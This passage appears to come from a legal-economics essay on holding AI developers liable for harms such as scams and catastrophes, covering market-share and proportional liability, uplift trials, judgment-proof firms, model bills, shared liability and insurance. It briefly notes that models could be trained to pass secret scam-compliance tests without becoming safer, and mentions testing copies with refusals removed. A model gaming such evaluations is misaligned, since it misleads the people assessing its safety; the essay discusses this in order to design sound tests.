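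California's version has almost the opposite effect. The safest developers gain most from being traceable, and as they leave the pool, the average danger of the remaining models rises, which gives the next safest a reason to leave too. A dangerous developer would prefer to stay anonymous, but it would have fewer careful competitors to share the damages with. This argument holds only if tracing is reliable enough to prove a developer's innocence. A missing watermark is not enough by itself, since a scammer may have removed it.

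### Tokens, downloads or revenue

A pill is a natural unit of sale, but AI has no equivalent. Suppose any one of three developers could have caused a $10 million loss. The first sells access to an expensive model, the second sells access to a cheap one, and the third gives away its weights and earns a little from support.

| Measure | Expensive model | Cheap model | Open weights | Open-weight developer pays |
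|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 60% | 35% | 5% | $0.5 million |
| Tokens generated | 25% | 45% | 30% | $3 million |
| Downloads | 0% | 0% | 100% | $10 million |

Revenue is easy to verify but has little to do with danger, and using it would favour whoever charges least. Download counts are almost useless, because one copy may serve a million people while another sits unused. Tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, are the closest measure of use. Companies that run their own models can count them, but nobody can count the tokens processed by copies on private computers, so the 30 per cent in the table would be an expert's guess.

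Total use is still too broad a measure of market share. The DES courts counted only pills sold for use in pregnancy, because the drug also had other uses. Similarly, in a scam case, text that a model wrote for accountants should not count towards its developer's share. The ideal figure would be the number of scam letters each model writes, but finding it would again require measuring risk.

A court could partly solve this problem with a test. Experts would send each model the same few thousand requests for scam letters and multiply its compliance rate by its share of tokens. If the three models complied 1, 2 and 10 per cent of the time, their developers' shares of liability would be about 6, 22 and 72 per cent, and the open-weight developer would pay $7.2 million. Developers might train their models to pass the test without making them much safer, so the experts would have to keep the requests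 secret and change them often. For an open-weight model, they should also test a copy with its refusals removed.

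## Proportional liability when causation is uncertain

To win against an AI developer, the victim of a scam letter has to show that the developer's model made a difference to her loss, and usually she can't. Tracing the letter to its source helps her only if a model wrote it. Even then, the scammer might have succeeded without the model, as scammers did long before language models existed.

Courts normally require a victim to prove that the defendant's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence in American law and the balance of probabilities in English law. A victim who shows a 51 per cent chance recovers her whole loss, while one who shows a 49 per cent chance recovers nothing. Under proportional liability, each would instead recover her loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant's conduct caused it.

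### What the 50 per cent threshold rewards

Suppose a region has 100 frauds a year, and each costs its victim $10,000. A developer releases a model, nothing else changes, and the number rises to 120. The model caused 20 of these frauds, but nobody can tell which 20. The chance that it caused any given fraud is 20/120, or 16.7 per cent, so all 120 victims would lose in court, and the developer would pay nothing for the $200,000 of harm its model caused.

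In a second region, the model raises the number of frauds from 10 to 30. It again causes 20 frauds, but the chance that it caused any particular one is now 20/30, or 66.7 per cent. All 30 victims win, and the developer pays $300,000 for $200,000 of harm.

| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds without the model | 100 | 10 |
| Frauds with the model | 120 | 30 |
| Chance that the model caused a given fraud | 16.7% | 66.7% |
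| Harm the model caused | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer pays under the usual rule | $0 | $300,000 |
| Developer pays under proportional liability | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Proportional liability makes a developer pay for as many cases as its model caused, however many cases have other causes. If the model adds A cases to a background of B, the chance that it caused any given case is A/(A + B). The developer pays that fraction of each victim's loss, and there are A + B victims, so it pays for A cases in total.

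Epidemiologists call this chance the attributable fraction. It equals 1 − 1/R, where the relative risk R is the rate of harm with the defendant's conduct divided by the rate without it. The fraction exceeds one half only when R exceeds 2, so English judges speak of a "doubles the risk" test. In the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), Lord Phillips warned that a relative risk just over 2 is a "tenuous basis" for deciding what caused a particular person's disease. The probability is then barely above one half, and the studies behind the figure may be unreliable.

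The economic case against the threshold dates from the 1980s. Shavell (1985), in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, used a theoretical model to show that a 50 per cent threshold can distort behaviour. A party whose probability of causation is always below the threshold escapes liability, while one whose probability is always above it pays too much. Rosenberg (1984), in *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases*, reached a similar conclusion about products such as DES and asbestos. Victims of mass exposure often cannot meet the usual standard of proof, and lawyers have little reason to take their cases one at a time. Rosenberg argued for proportional payment and procedures for deciding many claims at once. Makdisi, in *Proportional Liability*, would apply the proportional rule throughout tort law.

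The threshold also gives odd rewards for precautions. If the developer in the second region halved its model's effect, there would be 20 frauds, and the chance that the model caused any one of them would be exactly 50 per cent. The developer would then pay nothing, saving $300,000 by preventing $100,000 of harm, and would have no reason to prevent the other ten frauds. It would also owe nothing if its model still caused 20 frauds but ordinary fraud rose from 10 cases to 25, because the chance that the model caused any one of the 45 frauds would fall to 44 per cent.

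The $30 million precaution, which halves a 2 per cent chance of a $10 billion disaster, shows the same problem under negligence. If a careless developer skips it and the disaster happens, there is a 50 per cent chance that the precaution would have prevented it. That is not "more likely than not", so on a strict view of causation the developer owes nothing. The same is true of any precaution that removes half of a risk or less, even though good safety work often consists of many such precautions. Under proportional liability, a developer whose liability covered the whole harm would owe half of it, $5 billion, if the disaster occurred. Its expected payment would be $100 million, which equals the precaution's value to society.

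### Lost chances in medicine

American courts have gone furthest towards proportional payment in cases about late diagnosis. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, a doctor failed for about three years to order tests for a patient with stomach complaints, although he knew the patient was at high risk of stomach cancer. The patient died of the cancer, and the jury found that he had a 37.5 per cent chance of survival when the doctor was first careless. Under the usual rule, his family would have recovered nothing for his death because he would probably have died anyway. The jury instead multiplied the full value of the claim, $875,000, by 37.5 per cent and awarded $328,125.

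The court upheld this award in 2008 without relaxing the standard of proof. It treated the lost chance of survival as the injury, so the family still had to prove that the doctor's carelessness had more likely than not reduced that chance. The court also limited its decision to medical negligence. Doctors undertake to give patients the best chance they can, and many diseases have good survival statistics. A developer makes no such undertaking to a stranger robbed by a scammer, and there are no comparable statistics for that kind of harm. A patient whose cancer was missed by an AI diagnostic system would have a much better argument for extending the rule.

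In any case, the lost-chance formula would undercompensate fraud victims. Suppose the first region has 100,000 people, so the model raises each person's yearly risk of fraud from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Each person has lost a 0.02 per cent chance of avoiding a $10,000 loss, worth $2. Paying every resident $2 would cost the developer the correct $200,000, but paying only the 120 victims would cost it $240. The attributable fraction gives each victim $1,667 instead. The two formulas agree in *Matsuyama* only because the patient's chance of survival fell to zero.

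According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, most states that had considered the question by 2008 accepted lost-chance claims in some form. But a Michigan statute, which the state's Supreme Court examined in *Stone v Williamson* (2008), bars recovery for a lost opportunity unless the opportunity was better than 50 per cent. English courts have also refused such claims. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital took five days to diagnose a 13-year-old boy's hip injury. Prompt treatment would have had a 25 per cent chance of preventing his disability, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that he could recover nothing for losing that chance.

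### Asbestos and increased risk

English judges were more generous to workers with mesothelioma, a fatal cancer that asbestos causes. A worker might have breathed in asbestos at several firms, and medical science could not identify which firm's fibres had started the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords held that such a worker could sue any employer that had carelessly and materially increased his risk. Lord Bingham observed that otherwise an employer could avoid these claims by hiring only people who had already breathed in too much asbestos elsewhere. The usual causation rule protects a developer whose model adds to an existing fraud problem in much the same way.

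*Fairchild* left open how much each employer owed. In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords decided that each should pay in proportion to the risk it had created. Lord Hoffmann compared the employers to people holding different numbers of raffle tickets. He thought a defendant who certainly caused a harm should pay for all of it, even if others caused it too, but that it is unfair to make a defendant pay in full if it only may have caused the harm.

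The decision left victims to bear the shares of firms that no longer existed. Mr Patterson, one of the workers in the joined appeals, had 83.22 per cent of his exposure at two firms that were insolvent, as were their insurers. Two solvent firms were responsible for the rest in roughly equal parts. The rules would have applied to a loss of £100,000 as follows.

| Rule | Most that one solvent firm owes | Family can collect |
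|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | £0 | £0 |
| *Barker* | About £8,400 | About £16,800 |
| Compensation Act 2006 | £100,000 | £100,000 |

Parliament reversed *Barker* for mesothelioma within three months, through section 3 of the *Compensation Act 2006*, which makes each responsible person jointly and severally liable. This protects victims well but can make a firm pay for far more harm than it caused. In *Sienkiewicz*, light exposure at a factory had raised a worker's risk of mesothelioma from 24 cases per million to 28.39, which gives an attributable fraction of about 15.5 per cent. Her employer was liable in full. An employer in that position that paid in full for every mesothelioma case among its exposed workers would pay for about six and a half times the harm it had caused.

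*Barker* still governs other diseases. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks Ltd & Ors* (2016), a man had died of lung cancer after working with asbestos for many employers. His son sued six of them, which together accounted for 35.2 per cent of the exposure, and recovered £61,600 of a £175,000 loss. The Court of Appeal separated the question of what had caused the cancer from the question of whose asbestos was responsible, and applied the proportional rule only to the second. The son could prove the first in the ordinary way, because asbestos had raised his father's risk more than fivefold.

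If a court followed that order in an AI case, it would first ask whether AI more likely than not caused the loss, and only then divide the loss among developers. The claims of victims in the first region would fail because they could not prove that AI was the more likely cause.

They might cite *Sienkiewicz*, where the worker did not have to pass such a test. But the other possible cause of her disease was asbestos in the general atmosphere, and in *Barker* Lord Hoffmann limited the special rule to cases where the possible causes work in the same way. The rule does not cover a baby who may have gone blind because of excess oxygen or because of one of four unrelated conditions, as in *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988). A fraud victim could reply that a false letter deceives its reader in the same way whoever wrote it. But the judges created the exception for gaps in medical science,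 and a court may be unwilling to extend it to evidence that is missing because a company deleted its logs.

Lord Phillips raised a more basic puzzle in *Sienkiewicz*. If a court can estimate a firm's share of the risk well enough to divide the damages, it can also conclude that a firm with a small share probably did not cause the disease, which seems to be a reason to dismiss the claim against that firm. But when six firms each have a small share, this reasoning would excuse all six, even though asbestos from at least one of them certainly killed the worker.

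### A European proposal and the EU's presumptions

The *Principles of European Tort Law*, a proposal for future law by the legal scholars of the European Group on Tort Law, would apply proportional liability more broadly. Article 3:103 would make each of several possible wrongdoers pay according to the likelihood that it caused the damage. It also covers an activity that probably harmed some of a group of victims but not all of them. This is almost exactly the situation in the first region, where each of the 120 victims would recover 16.7 per cent of their loss. Under Article 3:106, victims bear the part of the loss that corresponds to possible causes within their own sphere, such as an existing illness.

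Oliphant (2016), in *Causation in Cases of Evidential Uncertainty*, argues that the case for proportional liability is stronger when the defendant has certainly harmed somebody, even if nobody knows whom, than when it only created a risk that may have harmed nobody. On this view, the developer in the first region has a weak objection to paying, because its model certainly caused 20 frauds. A developer whose model a terrorist consulted before a single attack has a stronger objection, since the model may have made no difference. Oliphant insists only that the law should not treat the weaker case for liability more generously than the stronger one, not that each kind of case has one correct answer.

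The EU's revised Product Liability Directive instead makes defects and causation easier for victims to prove. Under Article 9, a victim who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. The court must also presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a victim may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

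Suppose an AI system that sets drug doses has a proven defect, and a patient suffers a typical overdose injury worth €100,000. The court presumes that the defect caused it. The developer then produces hospital data showing that the defect raised such injuries from 100 a year to 120. If the court accepts this as a rebuttal, the patient gets nothing. If it does not, she gets €100,000. She never gets €16,700. The presumptions make it more likely that a victim wins, and they give developers a good reason to keep records, but a developer's payments can still be far above or below the harm it caused. (The fraud victims could not use the Directive at all, since their losses are purely financial.)

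### How much the model helped the wrongdoer

When a criminal uses an AI model, the probability of causation depends on how much the model improved the chance of success, which AI researchers call uplift. If an attacker's chance of success was 10 per cent with the model and would have been 7 per cent without it, the attributable fraction is 3/10. For an attack that caused $20 million in damage, the developer would owe $6 million.

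The hard part is defining "without the model." Suppose the developer carelessly left out a safeguard, and experts estimate the attacker's chances of success under several alternatives.

| What the attacker would have had instead | Chance of success | Attributable fraction | Developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and textbooks | 4% | 60% | $12 million |
| The same model with the missing safeguard | 7% | 30% | $6 million |
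| A rival developer's model | 9% | 10% | $2 million |

The first row applies under strict liability for supplying the model, provided that no other model was available. The second applies under negligence, since the developer's fault was leaving out the safeguard. But if the safeguard had blocked an attacker, the attacker might have switched to the rival's model. In that case, only the last percentage point was due to the developer's carelessness.

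This argument becomes dangerous when every developer can use it. If five companies carelessly release equally helpful models, removing any one of them changes nothing, so each company's uplift is zero and none of them pays. The same problem arises in the boiler example when any two of the four failings would have been enough. A court could exclude carelessly released rival models from the comparison, or measure the uplift of all five together. It would still have to include models that careful developers had lawfully published. Every capable open-weight model therefore permanently reduces what later developers could owe and their incentive to add safeguards.

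Success rates also don't capture all of the harm. The frauds in the first region might have risen from 100 to 120 because scammers succeeded more often, or because a fifth more people took up fraud once it became easy. An experiment that gives everyone the same task would detect only the first effect, although the second could well be larger. Crime statistics would include both, but it would be hard to separate either from other changes that year.

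A court could easily discount the developer's liability twice. If it reduced the $20 million to $6 million for uncertain causation, and a jury then put 90 per cent of the fault on the attacker, the developer would owe only $600,000. The $6 million is already the average harm that the safeguard would have prevented. If the safeguard cost $2 million for each such attack, the developer would add it to avoid paying $6 million but not to avoid paying $600,000. Where it applies, section 14 of the Restatement would prevent the second discount by making a party that failed to guard against a crime owe the criminal's share too.

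### What an uplift trial can prove

Researchers already measure uplift, mainly to help companies and governments decide how dangerous a model is. In mid-2025 the research organisation Active Site ran one of the most realistic trials so far. About 150 people with little laboratory experience spent several weeks attempting laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Half were randomly given access to leading language models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

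About 5 per cent of the group with AI completed the central set of tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of roughly 0.7 to 2.6.

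Taken at face value, a ratio of 1.4 means an attributable fraction of about 29 per cent. The developer would then pay nothing under the usual rule, but 29 per cent of the loss under proportional liability. The bottom of the range, however, would imply that the models were a hindrance, and the top would imply a fraction of about 62 per cent, making the developer liable in full under the usual rule. A judge would have good reason to refuse to base a large award on these figures alone.

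Such a trial also differs from a real case in other ways. The volunteers were novices doing harmless work, while a defendant's user might be a trained biologist or might have given up at the first failure. Completing one laboratory step is only a small part of carrying out an attack. The models tested are also well over a year old, and later ones are far more capable, so the result may greatly understate what a current model adds. A court would need a figure for the model and kind of user in its case.

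Trials of simpler crimes, such as fraud, could be more useful. Researchers could fairly easily recruit several thousand people, send them scam messages written with and without a given model, and measure how many respond. The tasks are quick, and the test closely resembles the crime. Proportional liability therefore seems likely to become practical for fraud sooner than for biological attacks, where the possible harm is much greater.

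Evidence about the particular crime can also change the estimate. Suppose an attacker's computer shows that he spent four months failing to make a piece of malicious software work, and that it worked an hour after a model corrected it. Most judges would probably find that the crime would more likely than not have failed without the model, rather than apply an average of 29 per cent. If he had already finished the software and used the model only to translate a ransom note, the estimate should be close to zero.

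### Paying the wrong people

Proportional liability gives money to people the defendant never harmed. In the first region, 100 of the 120 victims would have lost their savings anyway, yet each receives $1,667. The other 20 receive the same amount, although the model cost each of them $10,000.

| First region | Usual rule | Proportional liability |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to people the model did not harm | $0 | $166,667 |
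| Not paid to people it did harm | $200,000 | $166,667 |
| Total misdirected | $200,000 | $333,333 |

The usual rule misdirects less money here, and also in the second region, where it overpays by $100,000 while proportional liability misdirects about $133,000. This is one of the better arguments for a threshold. *Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar 1997), a survey of the economic literature, has separate sections on the case for threshold rules and the case for proportional ones. Which rule is better depends on the purpose of liability. Compensation requires the money to reach the right people, while deterrence depends only on the developer's total bill, which proportional liability gets right.

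Victims in the second region, who have strong cases, would also receive only $6,667 each instead of the $10,000 they recover now. If a legislature kept full damages above 50 per cent and added proportional damages below it, developers would pay the right amount in the first region and too much in the second, so on average they would pay for more harm than they caused.

### Uncertain baselines and small claims

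The proportional formula needs an estimate of how much harm would have happened without the model, and small errors in that estimate can greatly change what the developer owes. If the true background in the first region was 110 frauds instead of 100, the model caused only 10 frauds instead of 20, and the developer should pay half as much. The same 10 per cent error in the second region, from 10 frauds to 11, changes the number the model caused only from 20 to 19. Estimates of the harm caused by the model are therefore least reliable where it adds little to a large background, which is also where proportional liability would create most of the new claims. This is a serious practical problem because good data on AI-enabled fraud are scarce.

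The usual rule needs the same estimate, though, and it magnifies errors near the threshold. Raising the estimated chance from 49 to 51 per cent moves a victim from no compensation to full compensation, but increases a proportional award by only about 4 per cent. Random errors also tend to cancel out for a developer that faces many claims, although a consistent bias does not. A cautious court could refuse any award unless the evidence clearly showed some increase in harm, and then use an estimate towards the low end of the range. Developers would pay somewhat too little on average, but still much more than they would now in cases like the first region, where they would currently pay nothing.

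Proportional liability also makes claims smaller. A victim who would barely find it worthwhile to sue for $10,000 would not sue for $1,667, and each victim needs the same expensive statistical evidence. The rule would have little effect on fraud unless many small claims could be combined.

### The developer that never measures

A developer often has the best access to information about its model's uplift, but a proportional rule gives it a reason not to collect that information. If the developer in the first region runs a careful study and finds a fraction of 16.7 per cent, it gives the victims the figure they need to win $200,000. Without the study, they may be unable to prove anything.

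A court or legislature could respond by setting a default figure, similar to the EU's presumptions. Suppose the law presumes that a developer that has not tested its model caused 50 per cent of the frauds in which scammers used the model. If scammers used the model in all 120 frauds, an untested developer would owe $600,000, and a study that proved the true figure would save it $400,000.

A default of 50 per cent would give the developer in the second region no reason to pay for a study, because its true fraction is 66.7 per cent and the study would increase its liability. The default would have to be higher than almost any developer's true figure, perhaps close to 100 per cent, before the most dangerous developers had a reason to measure. Such a high default would be harsh on a small fine-tuner that could not afford a trial, so the law might apply it only to large developers, or let small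 firms rely on the published results for the model they had modified. Developers could also design studies to find little uplift, for instance by recruiting volunteers who barely know how to use the model. An independent tester would be harder to influence, particularly if the developer could not choose it.

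## Harms larger than a firm can pay for

Even if a court could measure exactly what share of a disaster's harm an AI model caused, the developer might be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages it owed.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gave the standard analysis of how being unable to pay for a harm affects incentives. Someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000, because either would take everything he has. He will therefore take too little care, and he may also take up activities that are not worth their risks. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage, because it has only $100 million to lose.

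### A $1 trillion harm

Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion harm, and a precaution would cut the chance to 0.05 per cent. The expected harm falls from $1 billion a year to $500 million, so the precaution is worth $500 million a year to society. If the developer has $100 billion to lose and is strictly liable, its expected loss falls only from $100 million a year to $50 million, so it will not spend more than $50 million a year on the precaution. Once the harm exceeds W, the amount the developer has to lose, a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of harm from p to q is worth (p − q) × W a year to the developer, however large the harm.

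The gap is even wider for precautions that make a disaster smaller. An emergency system that limited the harm to $200 billion would save society an expected $800 million a year but save the developer nothing, because the disaster would bankrupt it either way. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people.

Shavell finds that the problem is milder under negligence, because a careful firm escapes liability. On the generous view of causation, the precaution would then save the developer $100 million a year instead of $50 million. But negligence has this effect only if the court treats the precaution as part of reasonable care.

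The rules for dividing damages make surprisingly little difference to a harm of this size.

| Rule, with strict liability | Developer owes | Developer pays | Yearly value of the precaution to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Several liability, 20% share | $200 billion | $100 billion | $50 million |
| Proportional liability, 30% chance of causation | $300 billion | $100 billion | $50 million |
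| Several liability, 5% share | $50 billion | $50 billion | $25 million |

The choice of rule affects what the developer pays only if its share is below 10 per cent. That could easily happen when a criminal misuses the model, and joint and several liability would then double the incentive in the last row. But no rule in the table can raise the developer's incentive above $50 million. Adding other defendants helps the victims. If a deployer with $50 billion were also liable, they would collect $150 billion, and the deployer would have an incentive worth $25 million a year to see the precaution taken. Even then, the firms could not pay more than their combined assets.

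### What a leading developer has to lose

Anthropic's finances are unusually easy to examine because it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Investors valued it at $965 billion in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

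This valuation is the best reason to think the judgment-proof problem is smaller than it looks. If the owners stood to lose all $965 billion, the precaution would be worth about $480 million a year to them, almost its full value to society. However, a $1 trillion disaster would probably wipe out much of the company's value under any liability rule, because customers would leave and governments would restrict its models. The owners already have that reason to be careful, so liability can add only the risk of losing whatever value remained.

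Victims can collect a company's cash and whatever buyers will pay for the rest of it, but not its valuation, and they may have to share the money with other creditors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. These are mostly future purchases, but if the company failed, suppliers could claim for broken contracts and would generally have the same priority as the victims.

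Some disasters would cost more than Anthropic's entire valuation. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites estimates of $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion in costs to the United States from the coronavirus pandemic. Anthropic's cash would just cover the damage from Katrina, while its valuation would cover 6 per cent of the pandemic's costs. A small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model has very few assets to lose in either case.

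### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, would treat training and releasing frontier AI models as an abnormally dangerous activity. Victims would have to prove only that the AI model caused the harm, whereas the Institute's other model bill requires them to prove that it was defective. The Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that proving carelessness or a defect is an impossible burden when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories.

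The Act would apply if a model killed at least 100 people, substantially injured at least 500, did more than $1 billion of damage to property, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The deaths and injuries could come from a single event or add up over twelve months. If a developer's models caused 100 separate deaths in a year through bad medical advice, the Act would apparently cover all of them, but only the ordinary law would apply if there were 99. A model with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly reach 100 deaths without causing anything most people would call a catastrophe.

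Only companies that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run would count as frontier developers, though each state could change the figure. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be jointly and severally liable. A developer that paid could then claim contribution from the others. The court would consider how much each developer's additions to the model's capabilities caused the harm, how much it contributed to the way the model was deployed, and how close its actions were to the harm in time and function.

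Deployers, users, cloud providers and universities would owe nothing under the Act unless they were part of the same group as the developer. They would remain liable under other laws, so the exemption should not make them less careful. Contracts requiring them to indemnify a frontier developer would be void.

The Act would work well for harms between $1 billion and the amount a developer can pay. In the earlier example of a $10 billion harm, the developer would bear the whole loss and would take the $30 million precaution without a court having to judge its safety work. The Act would also settle whether a developer is liable for the full amount of a very large harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability in such cases because they think "enormous" liability is unfair.

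For the $1 trillion harm, the developer would still lose only $100 billion, because the Act does not require insurance or a minimum level of assets. The Act could even weaken the incentive to take a particular precaution. A careful developer would no longer escape liability, so the precaution would be worth $50 million a year to it instead of $100 million. This is a drawback if courts are good at judging care, which is doubtful for AI. But the Act would also make a careful developer count at least part of the remaining risk when it decides whether to release the model.

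Developers that publish a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes that any copy or modified version caused within five years. This seems a reasonable compromise, since older models fall behind while defences improve, but the drafting is unclear. Another provision makes every developer in the chain, including those that released weights, liable with no time limit. A victim injured in the sixth year could argue that this provision still applies. The Institute's summary suggests that it intended liability to end after five years, so a legislature should make that explicit.

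### Making competitors pay the excess

Friedman proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the harm, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest in proportion to their riskiness. Friedman models the scheme on the associations through which American insurers pay the policyholders of a failed insurer.

Suppose there are five developers with $100 billion each, and one of them causes the $1 trillion harm.

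| | Strict liability alone | With shared residual liability |
|---|---|---|
| The responsible developer pays | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| The other four pay | $0 | $400 billion |
| Victims go without | $900 billion | $500 billion |
| Yearly value of the precaution to the responsible developer | $50 million | $50 million |
| Yearly value of the precaution to the other four | $0 | $200 million |

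The scheme gives the responsible developer's four competitors a reason to want the precaution taken, but it gives the developer no new reason to take it. If the precaution costs $150 million, the developer will not buy it alone, but the other four would gain $200 million from it and could pay for it or pressure the developer to take it. The proposal therefore depends on what competitors can find out about each other and how they can act on what they find.

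Friedman is optimistic on both points. Developers understand the technology better than regulators do and could act faster. They might agree on safety practices and outside audits, or form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and charge safer members less. They would also have a reason to share tools for controlling AI systems. At present, a company that invents such a tool finds it hard to profit from because others can copy it. Under this scheme, the company would benefit whenever a competitor used the tool.

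Tool sharing is the most convincing part of this argument. Monitoring is harder because a developer's most dangerous model may be one it has not released, and no company wants competitors inspecting that. Each of the four developers would prefer that the other three do the monitoring. A developer that discovered a reckless competitor could not expel it from the scheme, since the statute would make everyone pay regardless. A workable law would probably need to give the group the right to audit its members and to charge more to those that failed an audit.

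Such cooperation could conflict with antitrust law. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would pass the usual test, in which courts weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. An exemption for sharing test results would be fairly harmless. An agreement to delay a dangerous model is a harder case. It could be the most useful agreement the developers ever make, but a cartel would also agree to delay new products to keep prices high. A public official could approve each such agreement, but this would lose some of the speed that makes the proposal attractive.

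Another worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will pay. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible developer pay everything it can before anyone else contributes, so its incentive to take care is no weaker than before. Friedman also considers lower thresholds, in case the developer is close to an important safety discovery and its failure would set everyone back. But if the others paid everything above $20 billion, the precaution would be worth only $10 million a year to the developer. Loans that it had to repay would restore part of the incentive. A simpler answer is for a bankruptcy court to let the company keep operating for the benefit of its victims while the shareholders lose their investment.

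The way the design measures riskiness may be its weakest part. Friedman suggests a formula based on inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI, much as the federal agency that insures bank deposits charges banks according to financial measures. These inputs mostly measure size. A developer that spent $150 million on better safeguards would still owe the same share, because it would use as much computing power as before. Market-share liability has the same defect when payments depend only on sales. Friedman criticises regulations with a fixed parameter threshold because new designs can be dangerous at smaller sizes, and the formula could go out of date in the same way. Independent safety tests would be a better basis, if developers could not learn to pass them without becoming safer.

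The scheme could also bankrupt careful companies. In the example, all five developers lose everything, so a developer that expects a competitor to ruin it anyway has less reason to be careful. A yearly limit on each company's payments would help. Friedman accepts that the scheme has little effect if courts rarely hold developers liable.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance can make a company bear a cost for the risk of a harm too large for it to pay for, because the company pays the premium every year whether or not the disaster happens. Shavell explains that companies tend to buy too little insurance because part of the premium covers losses they would never have borne themselves. If the man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, that part would be seven tenths of his premium. A legislature would therefore have to make the insurance compulsory.

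Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that compulsory insurance leads firms to take more care if insurers can observe how careful they are. Suppose the law required the developer to carry $500 billion of cover. An insurer that could verify the precaution would cut the yearly premium from about $500 million to $250 million, which gives the developer a good reason to take it. If the insurer could not verify it, the premium would be the same either way, and the developer might take less care than it would without insurance because it would have less to lose from an accident. Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement may then be better, although it excludes some small firms whose work is worth its risks.

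No insurer sells $500 billion of cover. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, which is 0.03 per cent of $1 trillion. Even if the insurer's price fully reflected the precaution, OpenAI would save only about $150,000 a year in premiums. Specialist AI policies for other businesses cover at most $25 million to $50 million.

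Anthropic is in a similar position. Its IPO filing warns that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Anthropic's insurance also did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer that a company owns and funds itself. Unless a captive buys cover from outside insurers, it adds no money beyond what the company already had.

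Ordinary business policies are becoming narrower too. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have filed to exclude AI, and that state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests. One insurer's wording excludes any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI. Not every insurer plans to use the exclusions it has obtained. An industry analysis checked 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of policy and found cover available in only 13 of the 112 combinations and limited cover in another nine. Businesses could still insure against some risks, including injuries and damage to physical property.

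Large AI losses are hard to insure mainly because many could happen at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million every year and can set its premiums accordingly. If all the businesses use the same model and a flaw in it harms them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. The average is the same, but in the second case the insurer needs about a hundred times as much money in reserve.

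The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. They point out that insurers already pay some AI claims under existing policies, and they expect a specialist market to grow, as one did for cyber attacks. Such a market seems likely to cover harm from a faulty hiring tool or a chatbot's bad advice, but is much less likely to cover a $1 trillion harm, which no private market insures in any industry.

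Whether insurers would make developers safer is also uncertain. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and rarely checked their customers' security. An article from the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, disputes their pessimism about insuring AI and finds considerable room for insurers to reduce harm. Insurers cannot yet see much of what happens inside an AI laboratory, and Shavell's result suggests that compulsory cover would be risky until they can.

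Gabriel Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). If no insurer would sell the cover, the developer could not release the model. Some people would regard that as the right result, but it would let insurers decide which models are released, and they may refuse cover either because a risk is large or because they cannot estimate it.

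### The nuclear scheme

Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1957, when private insurers would not cover commercial nuclear power on terms that electricity companies could afford. It passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which each reactor operator now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators pay towards the excess afterwards, up to about $160 million for each reactor. The Act caps the industry's liability at the total of these two layers, roughly $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress promises to take whatever further action it thinks necessary to compensate the public.

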